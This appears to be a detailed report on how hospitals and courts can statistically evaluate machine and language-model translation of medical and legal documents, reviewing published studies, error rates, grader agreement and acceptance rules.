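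| 2 | Impairs care | After surgery, expect changes in sensation | Expect changes in poetry |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist about limping | Call the cardiologist about (unintelligible) |
| 4 | Effect unclear | Call about lethargy | Call about excessive sleeping |
| 5 | No effect | Call the on-call resident | Call the resident |

The Seattle scale doesn't record whether the reader could notice an error, but a hospital could add that as a yes-or-no question with little extra work. A parent who reads about changes in poetry will know that something has gone wrong and may ask, but one whose asthma plan has lost its medicines sees a complete sentence and may not notice the omission.

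Translators can see that a meaning has changed but may not know whether the change matters medically. When a grader was unsure, two paediatricians rescored the section and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. A court could use the same design with a lawyer in place of the paediatricians and its own definitions of the scores. A score of 1 might mean losing liberty or a legal right, and a score of 3 might mean a wasted journey to the courthouse.

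### Setting the margin

*Through the looking glass*, a statistical explainer, points out that no finite sample can show that two things are exactly equal. Researchers therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will accept from the new method, before they see any results. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the shortfall, a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the study. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the new method is non-inferior.

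The Seattle team and its language services colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points on each scale, which is probably strict for fluency but too loose for severity. The average severity score drops by 0.2 if one section in five loses a single point, but also if one section in 20 falls from a perfect 5 to a 1, which means harm to the patient (0.05 × 4 = 0.2). A margin on the share of documents with a clinically impactful error would protect patients better than a margin on an average.

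Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) chose differently in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*. They scored translations from 0 to 100 and accepted a difference of up to 5 points in either direction. The gap between GPT-4o and the professionals was 1.6 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.5. The interval excludes zero, so the difference was probably real, but it was too small to matter by the standard the team had set.

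Axelsson suggests asking how much better the established method would have to be for its users to reject the new one despite its benefits. One clear benefit is getting a translation in minutes rather than days. Families should have some say in the answer, and Martos and colleagues caution against assuming how families weigh quality against speed.

### What the Seattle test found

Each cell gives the machine's average, then the professionals', then the gap with its 95% confidence interval.

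| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 v 4.20; 0.38 (0.23 to 0.53) | 4.61 v 4.70; 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.19) | 4.46 v 4.54; 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) | 4.66 v 4.69; 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.02 v 3.91; 0.89 (0.72 to 1.06) | 4.23 v 4.72; 0.49 (0.34 to 0.64) | 3.31 v 4.26; 0.95 (0.77 to 1.14) | 3.45 v 4.35; 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 v 3.70; 0.70 (0.55 to 0.84) | 3.82 v 4.36; 0.54 (0.40 to 0.68) | 3.45 v 4.03; 0.59 (0.42 to 0.76) | 3.59 v 4.42; 0.83 (0.66 to 1.00) |
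| Somali | 2.08 v 3.79; 1.71 (1.53 to 1.89) | 2.59 v 4.45; 1.86 (1.68 to 2.03) | 2.31 v 4.28; 1.97 (1.80 to 2.13) | 2.43 v 4.47; 2.05 (1.86 to 2.23) |

In Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, every interval is entirely above 0.2, so machine translation was clearly inferior on all four scales. In Spanish, it was inferior in fluency and non-inferior in adequacy and severity.

The Spanish result for meaning is harder to interpret because the interval ends exactly at the margin of 0.2. The team had decided in advance to treat an interval that reached the margin as evidence of inferiority, so it called the Spanish machine translations inferior in meaning. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes such results as indeterminate. That seems the better reading here, because the true gap could be as large as 0.2, or the machine could be very slightly better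 than the professionals.

These intervals are also probably a little too narrow. The calculation treats the 148 sections as independent, but they come from 34 documents, and sections of the same document share an author, a subject and a grader. If results within a document had a correlation of even 0.1, the 148 sections would provide about as much information as 111 independent ones. The machine would still fail in Somali with wider intervals, but the Spanish adequacy interval, which now ends at 0.19, could extend past the margin.

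### How an average hides a dangerous error

The Vietnamese machine translations averaged 3.82 out of 5 for adequacy, but 41% of the Vietnamese sections contained a clinically impactful error.

An average score can rank a harmful system above a safer one. Suppose that every section from system A scores 4 for severity, meaning that it has small flaws but none known to affect care. System B scores a perfect 5 on 93% of sections and a 1 on the other 7%. B has the higher average, 4.72 against 4.00, although only B's translations harm anybody.

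A translation can score well overall and still contain a critical error. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) graded chatbots' translations of Galen, the ancient Greek medical writer, under two rules. Under the first, a translation passed if it scored at least 87 out of 100. Under the second, it also had to contain no critical errors. On the harder of the two texts, six translations passed under the first rule and failed under the second. ChatGPT had the largest share of top marks on that text, 40%, but also the highest failure rate under both rules.

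### From sections to whole documents

Patients take home documents, not sections. If a share $p$ of sections contains a clinically impactful error, a document has $m$ sections and errors fall independently, the chance that the document contains at least one is:

$P = 1 - (1 - p)^m$

In Spanish, 10 of the 148 machine-translated sections had a clinically impactful error, so $p$ is 0.068, or about 7%. The average document had 148 ÷ 34, or about 4.4, sections, so the formula gives about a 26% chance that a document contains at least one such error. Roughly one family in four can therefore be expected to receive a document with a clinically impactful error, even though about 93% of sections have none. For a document with 20 sections, the chance is about 75%.

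| Version | Flawed sections (of 148) | Flawed documents (of 34) | Expected if errors fell independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 10 (7%) | 8 (23.5%) | 26% |
| Spanish, professional | 10 (7%) | 4 (11.8%) | 26% |
| Chinese, machine | 77 (52%) | 30 (88.2%) | 96% |
| Chinese, professional | 29 (20%) | 20 (58.8%) | 61% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 60 (41%) | 28 (82.4%) | 90% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 20 (14%) | 13 (38.2%) | 47% |
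| Somali, machine | 136 (92%) | 33 (97.1%) | Nearly 100% |
| Somali, professional | 19 (13%) | 11 (32.4%) | 45% |

The observed share is below the expected one in all eight rows. Part of the gap arises because documents vary in length, which lowers the true expectation slightly. The rest is probably because errors cluster. A translator who misunderstands a term will get it wrong throughout the page, and a badly written instruction will cause errors in several places.

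In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each produced 10 flawed sections. The professionals' were in four documents and the machine's were in eight, so twice as many families would have received a flawed document from the machine. A hospital should therefore count flawed documents and use the section scores to find out where the errors are.

### Why eight against four does not prove equality

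The study reports no significant difference between eight flawed Spanish documents and four, with a P value of 0.22. A P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two methods were equal. Many readers and researchers take a high P value as evidence that the methods are equal. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on methods, cites a review of 88 medical reports that claimed or investigated equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim was based only on a non-significant difference.

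Documents that were flawed in both versions, or in neither, don't show whether the machine or the professionals did better. The P value fits a split in which three documents were flawed in both versions, five only in the machine's and one only in the professionals', so the comparison rests on six documents. If the two methods were equally good, each of the six would be like a coin toss, and a split of five to one or more uneven, in either direction, would occur in 14 of 64 cases (22%).

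A small test can't prove that two methods are equally reliable. On the same split, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points in the machine's favour to 25 points in the professionals' favour. Among 600 Spanish-speaking families a year, the machine might therefore mislead anywhere from about 10 fewer than the professionals would to about 150 more. Even if the two methods really were equal, the hospital would need about 550 documents to have a good chance of ruling out a gap of more than five points.

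The Seattle team chose 148 sections to detect a difference of 0.2 in average scores, and the sample was large enough for roughly that. It was never large enough to compare rates of rare errors between documents. To measure a rate $p$ to within a distance $d$ either way, the usual formula for the sample is:

$n = 1.96^2 \times p(1 - p) / d^2$

Measuring a rate of around 5% to within three percentage points takes about 200 documents, and measuring it to within one point takes about 1,800. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* cites a Swedish study that planned to examine 2,000 hospital admissions to achieve this one-point precision.

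### What it means to find no errors

In the Boston study, Carreras Tartak and colleagues wrote a prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model from Anthropic, and improved it on batches of 10 to 20 instructions. Two native Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified medical interpreters reviewed the Spanish translations of the 100 random instructions. They scored each translation out of 5 for completeness, fluency, meaning, severity and overall quality. Any score of 3 or lower marked the translation as substandard, and the reviewer had to explain the score in writing.

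The average scores were 5.0 for completeness and severity, 4.9 for meaning and overall quality, and 4.8 for fluency. One reviewer gave one translation a 3 for both meaning and overall quality because it rendered "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*. After discussion, the team accepted the term as one of several correct ones and attributed the disagreement to regional vocabulary. The team therefore found none of the 100 translations unacceptable.

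Finding no errors in a test of $n$ documents doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives almost exactly $3/n$, which is the upper 95% limit on the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event with an operation. It works for samples larger than 30.

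For the Boston study the limit is 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. A department that issued 600 such instructions a year could therefore give up to 18 patients an unacceptable one. The reported interval for severity, from 5.0 to 5.0, describes the average score and not the chance of a bad translation, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

| Error rate to rule out | Documents needed if none has an error | If one has an error |
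|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

The hospital with 600 Armenian instructions a year would have to grade a full year's output and find no clinically impactful errors to show that fewer than 1 in 200 instructions had one. Even then, it could not show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. Testing can quickly rule out a bad system, but no practical test gives enough assurance about very severe and very rare errors, so the hospital needs other safeguards against them.

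The rule also assumes that the graders notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harms when a study reports none. If graders catch only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to $6/n$, and the Boston result is compatible with a rate as high as 6%.

### Whether graders agree

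Graders miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors in translated news and then review a set of marks. The translators added 30% to 41% more errors when reviewing their own marks, depending on the language pair, and 55% to 59% more when reviewing a colleague's.

Time and expertise matter at least as much as the scoring system. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) regraded English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition. The original graders spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. Native Russian speakers with verified English, following the same procedure without rushing, spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Expert translators using a more detailed procedure spent 6.3 minutes and marked 4.66.

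At the experts' pace, grading both versions of the 148 Seattle sections would take about 31 hours per language, or 62 hours if two people graded everything. A hospital that allows only an afternoon will find the system acceptable whatever its quality. For example, a grader who gives everything a 4 will make any system look non-inferior. Axelsson describes the same problem in clinical trials, where sloppy work hides real differences and so favours a finding that two treatments are alike.

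At least two graders have to grade the same texts to show whether they apply the same standard. In Seattle, graders did this only in the practice sets. Each section of the main test had one grader, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. The Boston study used four reviewers but reports no measure of agreement. Its averages for doctors and interpreters are close, but they could hardly have differed when nearly every score was 4 or 5. The one disputed term suggests that the reviewers were paying attention. No bad translation came up, so the study does not show whether they would have agreed about one.

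Simple percentages flatter graders when errors are rare. Suppose two people grade 100 sections, each flags five as dangerous, and only two of those are the same. They agree on 94 sections, which sounds excellent, yet they disagree about most of the sections that either of them flagged. Krippendorff's alpha is a standard measure that corrects for this:

$\alpha = 1 - D_o / D_e$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged five of the 100 sections at random would disagree on about 9.5 of them. The two people here disagreed on 6, so alpha is 1 − 6/9.5, or about 0.37. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

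Few translation tests reach an agreement of 0.667. Almaghout and colleagues compared human graders with one another and found lower agreement for nearly all the language pairs and subjects they examined. It was remarkably low for Maasai, a language of Kenya with little text available, and around zero or below for Hindi and Thai in one set of web texts. They concede that the target may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. Agreement was also worse when graders had to classify errors in fine detail. So a hospital is likely to get more consistent answers by asking two translators whether a page contains anything that could harm the patient than by asking them to sort every flaw into one of 20 categories. The grades are also likely to be least reliable in the languages where the hospital most needs them.

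The test can still be useful when agreement is low. If two Armenian translators disagree about whether a sentence is dangerous, a doctor can decide, and the disagreement may mean that patients would read the sentence in different ways.

### Writing the acceptance rule

An acceptance rule states, before testing, when a use will be approved, restricted or refused. Without one, people can use almost any result to support the decision they prefer. Martos and colleagues fixed their margin in advance but still described the same gap in meaning for Spanish as not significantly different, as failing the threshold and as inferior. Each description is accurate under some definition, so a manager who wanted to buy the system could quote the first and an opponent could quote the last.

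Federal law already requires a translator to review each page of the hospital's Armenian discharge instructions, so the hospital uses the test only to decide whether the system's drafts are good enough to review. Its rule might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part of the rule | Armenian discharge instructions |
|---|---|
| Texts | 100 whole instructions drawn at random from the past year, and 30 medication changes reported separately |
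| Comparison | Professional translations of the same texts |
| Grading | Two translators grade every text separately, and a doctor who doesn't know the source settles disputes about severity |
| What counts as flawed | Any clinically impactful error, whatever the average score |
| Approve | At most 10 of the 100 flawed, and no wrong drug or dose in the 30 |
| Restrict | 11 to 30 flawed, or any wrong drug or dose in the 30: draft only the parts without medicines |
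| Refuse | More than 30 flawed |
| Inconclusive | Graders' alpha on "flawed or not" below 0.5: retrain them, grade fresh texts and approve nothing meanwhile |

The limit of 10 should depend on how many patients would still receive a clinically impactful error. If 10% of drafts contain one and reviewers catch nine out of ten, 1% of patients still receive one, or 6 of the 600 each year. The true rate could also be higher than the test suggests, since a result of 10 in 100 is compatible with a rate of about 16%, which would mean about 10 patients a year. If the hospital can't accept that, it should set a lower limit or pay for a more thorough review. The professional translations provide a comparison. If 15 of them turn out to be flawed, either the graders are very strict or the hospital already has a problem with its professional translations.

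Raw machine translation needs a much stricter rule in the few cases where the law and the risk rating allow it. For simple appointment reminders, a hospital might require no critical errors in 300 messages, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%. This rule will reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 200 has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one error in 475 messages gives the same upper limit and passes good systems more often, but it takes more grading.

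Factories have long accepted or rejected batches by counting the faults in a sample, a method called statistical quality control. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to translation. An announcement on the industry site Slator recommends it for very small samples, such as a single sentence, because graders agree poorly on their quality.

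The person responsible for the decision should sign and date the rule before the graders start. If someone later argues that a system failed only because a threshold was too strict, they may be right, but the hospital should test the system against the new threshold on fresh texts, because people already know which threshold it would pass on the old ones.

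## How well current systems do on medical and legal texts

A hospital can't grade 100 documents from every translation product, so it has to pick one or two to test. Published studies can help it choose. They also show which kinds of text tend to be mistranslated, so the hospital can put more of those in its sample. However, most of the studies tested systems that are now at least a year old, and each covers only a few languages.

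### Emergency discharge instructions

In September 2024, Wu and colleagues used the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate their four model discharge texts into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The texts covered abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. For each language, one of the hospital's professional translators graded all 12 translations without knowing which system had produced them.

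ChatGPT-4 scored 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50, averaged over adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity. The only statistically significant gap within a language was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The translators saw potential harm in none of ChatGPT-4's texts, but Google Translate and Copilot each had two of four Albanian texts and one of four Portuguese texts with potential harm. One common cause of potential harm was an abbreviation that the system had mistranslated or left unexplained.

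Twelve short texts per system are too few to show that ChatGPT-4 was safe and the other two weren't. A system that produces no harmful translations in 12 texts could still have a true rate of harmful texts as high as 22%. The comparison with Google Translate depends on three texts, all of which favoured ChatGPT-4. If the two systems were equally safe, all three would still favour the same system one time in four by chance.

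The Vietnamese results are the hardest to interpret. The translator found nothing harmful and rated the three systems almost equally. But in Seattle, graders found a clinically impactful error in 41% of the Vietnamese sections translated by Microsoft's Azure system. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which ChatGPT made unacceptably many errors in Vietnamese instructions for care after surgery. These studies used different systems, texts and graders, so a hospital can't tell from them whether machine translation into Vietnamese is safe for its own patients.

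Older results varied even more by language. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Taira and colleagues, which found that Google Translate's accuracy on discharge instructions was 94% in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 81.7% in Chinese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. The Armenian result is a good reason for the hospital with the Armenian discharge instructions to test that language early. But it describes Google Translate as it was five years ago, so it doesn't justify rejecting a current system without testing it.

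### Radiology reports

A radiology report goes to another doctor, who may work in another country. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) translated 310 German reports from Heidelberg University Hospital into English with DeepL on 27 January 2026, using default settings and no glossary. Eight radiologists who worked in German, two of them senior doctors and six trainees, rated the translations from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected the wording. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each of the other 280 had one reader, which made 520 ratings.

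The radiologists gave 65% of the ratings as good or excellent and 11% as poor or unusable. These are some of the mistranslations they found:

| The German report | DeepL's English |
|---|---|
| *Mehrsklerosierung*, increased hardening of tissue, usually bone | Multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system |
| A joint between the bones of a finger or toe | The joint at the base of a toe |
| Changes in the brain's white matter | "Medullary" changes, which suggests a different tissue |

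DeepL translated the first one as a real diagnosis, correctly spelled, and a doctor who had only the English might order tests for it. Seibold and colleagues compared errors across several systems and found that the recurrent ones involved abbreviations, technical terms, anatomy and diagnoses. The systems also confused left with right and dropped negations, but less often.

The radiologists disagreed widely about which reports were bad. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was 0.078, barely better than chance. Of the 30 shared reports, 18 were rated poor or unusable by at least one of the eight readers, but only eight by two or more. If each reader had given that rating to 11% of the reports at random, about 18 would have received it at least once and about seven at least twice. The ratings therefore provide a fair amount of information about the readers but little about which reports were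 dangerous. The readers agreed much better on which words to change, so a hospital that tests radiology translations would probably learn more from readers' corrections than from their scores.

Seibold and colleagues also translated the reports with 51 system configurations and compared the wording of each translation with the radiologists' corrected versions. GPT-5.1 came closest. This is mildly encouraging for language models, because the corrected versions began as DeepL output and should have favoured systems with wording similar to DeepL's. But nobody graded GPT-5.1's translations for clinical safety, which the wording comparison can't establish because a translation that matches nearly every word can still name the wrong joint.

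### What rare terms do

Several of the radiology errors involve words that seldom appear outside a hospital. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, the 2026 study of Galen's Greek, measured the effect of such words. It used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate ten passages from each of two works. One work explains medical theory and has two published English translations. The other is a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists agreed on a score out of 100 for each of the 60 translations, and one critical error lowered the score as much as 25 minor ones.

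The theory passages averaged 95.2 and the recipe passages 79.9. Most of that gap came from two recipe passages that averaged 33.8, while the other eight averaged 91.4. To find out how those two differed, the researchers counted the rare words in each passage, defined as words whose dictionary form appears fewer than 50 times in a ten-million-word collection of ancient Greek. Rare words made up 41% and 43% of the two low-scoring passages and no more than 24% of any other passage.

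Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and the score was −0.97. Much of that figure comes from the two failed passages. Without them the correlation is −0.71, which narrowly misses statistical significance with only eight passages. The study is good evidence that very dense rare terminology makes these models fail, but it doesn't show the share at which failures begin, because no passage had a share between 24% and 41%.

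Some of the rare words are obscure even to scholars, but many have a well-known English equivalent that a person could find in a dictionary, such as *elelisphakos*, a kind of sage. When a language model works from its training alone, the word is so rare in its training data that its next-token probabilities are little better than guesses, but it still produces a translation. On one of the failed passages, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0, while Gemini made four and scored 65.8. On the other, Gemini did worst. Choosing the model with the best average score would therefore not have protected a reader from bad translations of the hardest passages.

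Modern technical vocabulary causes similar trouble. In *Current LLMs still cannot 'talk much' about grammar modules* (2026), ChatGPT translated 44 English linguistics terms into Arabic, and 11 matched the human translation. Exact matching is a strict standard, and some of the other 33 were close. Systems can translate general texts into Arabic well, though. In *Large Language Models or AI Agents for English to Arabic Translation?* (2026), human annotators gave GPT-5 mini an average of 4.53 out of 5. A hospital that saw only the second result might wrongly assume that its cardiology letters would be translated equally well.

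In languages with little training text, a model may produce words that don't exist. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) studied such words in language models' translations into Irish. A reader may guess the meaning of one of these words correctly or incorrectly.

The counting method is simple enough for a hospital to copy. Software can count how many words in each discharge template are rare in ordinary English, and the hospital can test the templates with the highest counts first. The Greek percentages won't apply to English, so the hospital should use the counts only to rank its own texts.

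### Why legal terms are a separate difficulty

The name of a medicine refers to the same substance in every country, but a legal term gets its meaning from one country's law and may have no match in another's. In English law, for example, a person can put property into a trust, which means that a trustee owns the property but must manage it for someone else's benefit. French law had no general equivalent until 2007, when it introduced the *fiducie*. Only certain professionals, such as banks and lawyers, can run one, and people can't use it to make a gift.

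A translator putting a will into French has only imperfect options for "trust". *Fiducie* reads well but may lead a French reader to assume that French rules apply. Keeping the English word and adding an explanation is accurate but long. A literal translation may mean nothing to the reader. The right choice depends on whether the reader is a lawyer who needs the exact concept or an heir who needs to know who controls the house. A translation system usually isn't told who will read the text, and it tends to produce one fluent term without warning that the match is poor. GPT-4 did this when it translated "to section you" into Portuguese, using a term that in Brazil refers to one specific kind of compulsory treatment.

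A single language can have several legal vocabularies, as Griebel's example from Swiss criminal law showed. A court testing machine translation from English into Spanish therefore has to decide whether its graders should accept legal terms used in Mexico, terms used in Spain, or plain explanations of the American concept.

Legal translation is easier where one legal system operates in several languages. Swiss federal law has German, French and Italian versions, so each concept in the German text already has an official French term. Hong Kong's courts apply the common law in English and Chinese, and its Department of Justice publishes glossaries. A county court in Ohio that writes to a Nepali speaker about an arraignment has no official Nepali term to look up. The largest tests of legal translation come from Switzerland and Hong Kong, so systems will probably do worse on that court's letters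 than they did in those tests.

### Swiss laws and Hong Kong judgments

Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (*SwiLTra-Bench*, 2025) collected more than 180,000 matched passages from Swiss laws, court press releases and headnotes, which are official summaries of landmark Supreme Court decisions. They tested systems from 2024. Two team members with at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law scored each translation of laws and headnotes from the four best systems, each from a different category. They scored for accuracy and completeness, with the official version beside the translation.

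| System | Laws (out of 100) | Headnotes (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1, a large language model that reasons before answering | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model with extra training on Swiss legal texts | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B, a dedicated translation system | 83.8 | 71.8 |

All four systems did better on laws than on headnotes. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that laws have a clearer, more regular structure, while headnotes are longer and leave more room for interpretation. The dedicated system scored 12 points lower on headnotes and Claude about five points lower, so a buyer who tested only laws would have underestimated the difference between the two systems. The scorers also agreed less about headnotes, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.56 for laws. In about 8% of cases the two scores were at least 30 points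 apart, so the gap between o1 and Qwen on headnotes is too small to be meaningful.

The best systems got similar automatic scores in every direction between German, French and Italian. Quality fell when they translated into Romansh, which fewer than 50,000 people in Switzerland speak, but o1 and Claude still did well when they translated out of it. Understanding a small language seems to be easier for a model than writing it. Machine translation is therefore likely to be riskier for a clinic that writes to patients in such a language than for an office that reads letters from them.

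In *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2025) tested 13 language models on translating English judgments from Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal into Traditional Chinese. Their method imitates a translation office. The software splits a judgment into sentences and looks up legal terms in the Department of Justice's glossaries. A model then translates each sentence, with the earlier ones as context. Four further copies of the model check the meaning, terms, citations and style, and send the sentence back for correction, usually two or three times.

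Ten certified legal translators compared three translations of 200 paragraphs from one criminal judgment without knowing where each came from: the official human translation, one by GPT-4o alone, and one by GPT-4o within this process. They rated the full process highest for accuracy and the official translation highest for coherence and style. That is an impressive result for a 2024 model, but it covers only one judgment, and the marks are averages, which can hide a critical error.

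Xuan and Kit also removed the glossary, and the scores of three smaller models all fell by 4.6 to 4.8 points out of 100. An automatic metric produced these scores, so they don't show how many wrong terms the glossary prevented. Using a legal model helped less than using a glossary. ChatLaw-33B, a model built for Chinese law, scored below Qwen-14B, a general model less than half its size.

Both studies' results call for caution because the official translations of Swiss laws and Hong Kong judgments are public, and the models may have seen them in training. The Galen researchers looked into the same possibility and found that the models' wording was much closer to the human translation for the work that already had published translations, even on passages where the specialists' scores were close. They took this as partial evidence that the models had memorized those translations. A model may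 do worse on a tenancy agreement or a police statement, which has no published translation to memorize.

### Contracts, and legal texts in Arabic

Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025), in *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, tested a 537-word English contract and a 116-word news text in Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. They used Google Translate, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early reasoning model) and two arrangements in which several copies of GPT-4o translate, review and edit. Translators with more than ten years' experience rated adequacy and fluency from 1 to 4. These are the adequacy scores:

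| System | Spanish | Catalan | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| GPT-4o | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.50 |
| o1-preview | 3.92 | 3.94 | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o, three steps in sequence | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.64 |
| GPT-4o, repeated revision | 3.86 | 3.72 | 3.56 |

The reasoning model came first in all three languages. The arrangements with several copies usually did slightly better than GPT-4o alone, but they processed roughly five to fifteen times as much text. The benefit was much smaller than in Hong Kong. The glossary may explain part of the difference, because a reviewer that looks up an official term has information the translator lacked, while copies of the same model are likely to make the same errors.

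The contract was longer and more technical than the news text, but Briva-Iglesias and Dogru report the scores for both together, so readers can't tell how much harder the contract was to translate. Two texts are also too few to estimate how often a translated contract would contain a critical error.

Some translation errors in contracts are visible only when the whole document is read. *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (2024) describes a contract in which Google Translate gave a single English term three different Turkish translations. A grader who saw any one of them alone might accept it. But lawyers assume that different words in a contract refer to different things, so three names for one loan could start a dispute about whether there are three loans. GPT-4 kept its terms consistent throughout, though it may have been less accurate within individual sentences. A court or legal aid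 office should therefore have graders read entire documents as well as sections.

The evidence on Arabic is weaker. Xuan and Kit summarise a 2024 study by Moneus and Sahari, which compared human and machine translations of English legal texts into Arabic and concluded that machine translation wasn't suitable, partly because of complex terminology and strict formatting. The summary gives no error rate. It may also be too negative, since Xuan and Kit call the Swiss results "unsatisfactory", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 94.6 for laws. *ArabLegalEval* (2024) reports scores for four systems that translated UN texts into Arabic, but the scores only measure how many words each translation shared with the official version. Court users' rights depend on the meaning, so a court would learn more from having two Arabic legal translators grade 50 of its own notices.

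### How often systems invent content

Researchers call a translation a hallucination when it departs from the original, for example by adding a fact. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 17 language models hallucinated on 33% to 84% of sentences across 11 languages. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model, had the highest.

Those rates, including the 33%, are high because the team tested the models on sentences that had already made at least one model hallucinate. Wu, Liu and colleagues, who are not the emergency department team, began with about four million English sentences from general sources. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated all of them, producing about 16 million translations. Three other models flagged suspected hallucinations, and five professional linguists confirmed 5,435 of them.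 The team then had all 17 models translate the sentences behind those confirmed cases.

The rate on ordinary text is far lower, at about 1 in 3,000 (5,435 confirmed cases out of 16 million), though the judges may have missed some cases. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes natural hallucinations as very rare, and reports that extra training reduced them by 96% on average.

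The count also includes failures that a reader would spot at once. About two thirds of the confirmed cases from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. A reader is much less likely to notice an added fact. In one example, the original said someone had got a TV box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation said they had bought it on Tmall, a shopping site. Additions made up 69% of the cases from Qwen3-Max.

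The rate also varied with text length. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, higher for longer ones, and highest, at about 0.24% or 1 in 400, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. Medicine labels, table cells and messages to an emergency line are often that short. A hospital whose software sends each box of a form to the translator separately may be creating short texts unnecessarily, and should test whether sending the whole form works better.

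If a discharge instruction has 20 sentences and 1 sentence in 3,000 contains a hallucination, about 1 document in 150 is affected, or 4 of the hospital's 600 a year. In Seattle, 8 of 34 machine-translated Spanish documents contained a clinically impactful error. Ordinary mistranslation therefore looks like a much bigger danger than hallucination, at least in well-supported languages. A language can also have few hallucinations but many serious errors. Chinese had only 51 of the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, against 1,025 for Portuguese, yet over half of Seattle's machine-translated Chinese sections had a clinically impactful error.

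The rate of 1 in 3,000 may not hold for Somali or Armenian, because all 11 languages had plenty of training text and the sentences were not medical or legal. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) covered a much wider range of languages. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, it included more than 100 translation directions, with widely varying amounts of training text. But it tested 2023 systems, so a hospital would still have to measure the rate for its own system and languages.

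### What makes the most difference

Each comparison below changes one thing and keeps the rest as similar as the study allowed.

| What changes | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Google Translate in 2021, Spanish v Armenian | 94% v 55% accurate | Taira and colleagues |
| Text type | Three 2025 language models, Galen's theory v his drug recipes | 95.2 v 79.9 out of 100 | The Galen study |
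| Text type | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Swiss laws v headnotes | 94.6 v 89.2 out of 100 | Niklaus and colleagues |
| System | Swiss headnotes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v MADLAD-400-7B | 89.2 v 71.8 out of 100 | Niklaus and colleagues |
| System | Albanian discharge texts, ChatGPT-4 v Google Translate | 3.75 v 3.19 out of 5 | Wu and colleagues |
| Customisation | Hong Kong judgments, Qwen-14B with v without a glossary | 81.9 v 77.1 out of 100, scored automatically | Xuan and Kit |

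The scales differ, so the rows can't be ranked precisely. Language seems to matter most, although each language has different graders, and stricter grading may explain some of the gap. The share of rare terms matters nearly as much in the worst passages but very little elsewhere.

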